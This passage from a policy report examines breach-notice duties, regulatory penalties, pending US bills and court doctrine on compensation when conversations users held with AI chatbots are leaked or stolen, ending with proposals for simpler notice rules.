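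The GDPR requires whoever holds personal data to protect it with security that matches the risk. After a breach, a company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless harm is unlikely. If the risk to people is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay. The law treats health data as especially sensitive, as Li notes in *Patient rights and AI medical chatbots*, but the duty to notify covers all personal data.

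The 72 hours would not have started for the three hosting providers in the Dragos experiment until they learned they had been hacked. Fines can also come too late to help. Finland's data-protection authority fined Vastaamo €608,000 in December 2021, after the company had gone bankrupt.

### Would a leak of named conversations require notice?

Every US state has a breach-notice law, but many apply only to listed types of data, such as identity and account numbers. The same leak can therefore have different results under the laws of Massachusetts (Massachusetts General Court), California (GovBuddy, *SB 446*, 2025), and Texas (Texas Legislature, *Business and Commerce Code*). The table covers a leak in which a thief has taken unencrypted text.

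| What the thief took | Massachusetts | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name and a chat about an affair | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| Full name and a chat about bipolar disorder | No notice | Probably notice | Notice |
| Email address, without a name or password, and a chat about bipolar disorder | No notice | No notice | Probably notice |
| Full name and a chat containing the user's social security number | Notice, if there is a substantial risk of identity theft or fraud | Notice | Notice |

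Massachusetts's breach notification law covers only social security numbers, driver's licence and state identity numbers, and financial account or card numbers. It also requires a substantial risk of identity theft or fraud, so a risk of blackmail or violence would not be enough.

California adds medical information, which includes "any information regarding an individual's medical history, mental or physical condition". The definition ends with the words "by a health care professional", which most naturally apply only to treatment and diagnosis, so a user's own account of her illness would count. A company could argue, however, that those words limit the whole definition to what a health professional has recorded.

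However, California's list requires a name unless the thief took a login and password. Vastaamo's extortionist needed only an email address to threaten a patient. Texas's law fits this threat better because it covers any information that identifies a person and relates to their physical or mental health. It also refers to "any individual", not only to Texans, so a company doing business in Texas might have to warn a Massachusetts user about a leak that her own state's law doesn't cover, though a company could dispute this.

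None of the three laws would require notice of the affair. A company may still send notice voluntarily, or because the same file contained a type of data on the list.

An *exposure* may not require notice either, because all three laws depend on whether someone acquired or used the data. 302.ai could have relied on this if it had no sign that criminals had downloaded its files. Chat & Ask AI would have had a weaker excuse, because a researcher copied the messages of 60,000 users, and the good-faith exceptions cover only a company's own employees and agents.

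California gives companies 30 days to notify users and Texas gives them 60, but both allow more time to work out the scope of the breach. A supplier must immediately tell the company that owns the data, which then must tell the users. Texas also fines companies up to $100 per person for each day they fail to take reasonable steps to notify, with a cap of $250,000 per breach. A company that owed notice to 2,500 people could reach the cap in one day. Texas can separately seek $2,000 to $50,000 for each violation of the law.

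### What regulators have punished

BetterHelp, an online therapy company, asked new customers about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and promised to keep their information private. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, the company gave customers' email addresses, IP addresses and some of their questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. The FTC did not accuse BetterHelp of sharing therapy sessions, but the fact that someone had sought therapy was itself private, as with Vastaamo's patient list.

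BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's order banned it from sharing health data for advertising and required it to ask past recipients to delete the data. About 800,000 customers were eligible for refunds, an average of less than $10 each.

GoodRx, a prescription-discount service, paid $1.5 million the same year for sharing users' health information with companies including Facebook and Google. The case was the first under the FTC's health breach rule, according to Mondaq. Under that rule, a company's own sharing of data can therefore count as a breach, even without an intruder.

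In December 2024, Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis and partly for failing to report a March 2023 breach, in which a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The authority also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. In 2025, the authority also fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million for having no valid legal basis for using people's data, an inadequate privacy policy and no effective age checks.

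No chatbot company appears to have faced a comparable penalty in the United States for losing users' conversations. The Trump administration has enforced consumer health-data rules less aggressively than its predecessor, according to Healthcare Dive.

### Two bills in Congress

The *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would ban data brokers, which trade in information they did not collect directly from people, from selling health and location data, and would ban everyone else from selling such data to brokers. Its definition of health data includes prompts typed into an AI system. The FTC, state attorneys general and individuals could sue, and a violation could cost a company up to 15% of its parent company's annual revenue.

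Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the bill on 25 June 2026, and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version on 13 July. Both bills went to committee. Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, lists no later action on the Senate version, and neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026.

The bill would reduce theft only indirectly. A broker could not lose prompts it never received, but the AI company would keep its own copy, and the bill would not require it to secure that copy, delete it or report a breach. The bill would not cover conversations about debts or affairs. It also seems not to cover direct sales, because if an AI company sold its own users' prompts to an insurer, neither company would be a broker.

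The Health Information Privacy Reform Act, S. 3097, would do more about theft. It would direct the US health department to write privacy, security and breach-notice rules for companies that HIPAA does not cover, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. The committee approved an amended version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) reports that the bill would let companies keep health information only as long as reasonably necessary. They could no longer treat data as anonymous just because they had removed a fixed list of identifiers.

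The full Senate and the House still had to vote on S. 3097, and the agencies would have 18 months after enactment to write the rules. Individuals could not sue under the bill. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's article, agencies that expect lawsuits tend to write narrow rules, so even a broad law might not clearly cover ordinary chatbot conversations.

### Why exposure alone rarely leads to compensation

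Someone whose conversations have been stolen but not yet used may be distressed without having lost any money. American federal courts require a concrete injury to hear a claim. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm does not by itself support a claim for damages. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the bureau had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the bureau had seen the false label in their files.

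Some victims of data theft have a stronger case than the 6,332, because an outsider has their information. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a federal appeals court let a former employee sue after a ransomware gang posted her data online, although no one had yet misused it. The court reasoned that her distress and the money she spent protecting herself could count as present injuries. Other federal courts have been stricter, especially when the thief has not published anything.

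Users who get into court may still recover little or nothing. Many states limit negligence claims for distress without physical injury, and providers' terms often require private arbitration or cap damages. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), a pilot sued after one federal agency told another about his HIV status. The Supreme Court held that "actual damages" under the Privacy Act, which covers federal agencies, did not include mental or emotional distress. The ruling does not bind claims against private companies, but it shows that the law can recognise a privacy violation without compensating people for distress, its main effect.

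California allows victims to recover roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving a financial loss, when a company's poor security lets someone steal certain unencrypted data. But the law covers similar data to the state's breach-notice law, so a name and a confession of adultery would not qualify.

European courts are more open to claims based on fear. After hackers published data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people can be compensated for a well-founded fear of misuse. The following month, it ruled that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. In that case, a shop had given a customer's documents to the wrong person and recovered them within about half an hour. Germany's highest civil court went further in 2024, holding that losing control of one's data is itself damage. It suggested about €100 for users whose details had been scraped from Facebook.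 Awards for a leaked intimate chat should be higher than for a leaked phone number, but they may still be too small to justify an individual lawsuit.

### How strict the duties should be

Companies object that automatic damages can be out of proportion to the harm. At $100 per person, a leak affecting a million Californians would cost at least $100 million, even if the thief never read a conversation. A small app maker might go bankrupt and leave nothing for the few users who were blackmailed. Companies also argue that people who get constant notices learn to ignore them. The European Commission accepted part of this argument in November 2025, when it proposed requiring companies to report only high-risk breaches to regulators, within 96 hours.

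People whose conversations are stolen can act on a warning. They can tell a spouse before an extortionist does, move money out of a cryptocurrency wallet, or change a plan to leave home. Over-notification is a reasonable worry when a shop loses a list of email addresses, but it is a weaker reason to stay silent about stolen conversations. There is also some evidence that notice helps. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that state breach notification laws had reduced identity theft by about 6%. Their study did not cover blackmail, where a warning might help more or less.

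Laws based on lists would also force a chatbot company to search everyone's stolen conversations to find out which users had mentioned an illness. A simpler law would require notice whenever someone takes readable conversations together with a name, email address or other account detail. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for encrypted data whose key the thief did not get, which would reward companies that leave the key with the user.

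Large automatic damages are harder to justify than a duty to notify users. A modest fixed sum for everyone whose conversations were exposed, with full compensation for proven blackmail, violence or serious distress, would give companies a reason to invest in security without spending most of the money on people who suffered little. Insurance or a reserve fund could help pay victims if the company failed.

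A breach notice can itself endanger a user. California requires the notice to be titled "Notice of Data Breach" and to list the types of information involved, and a violent husband could open such a letter from an app for abuse survivors. When users sign up, companies that hold personal-advice conversations should let them choose a safe address for breach notices.
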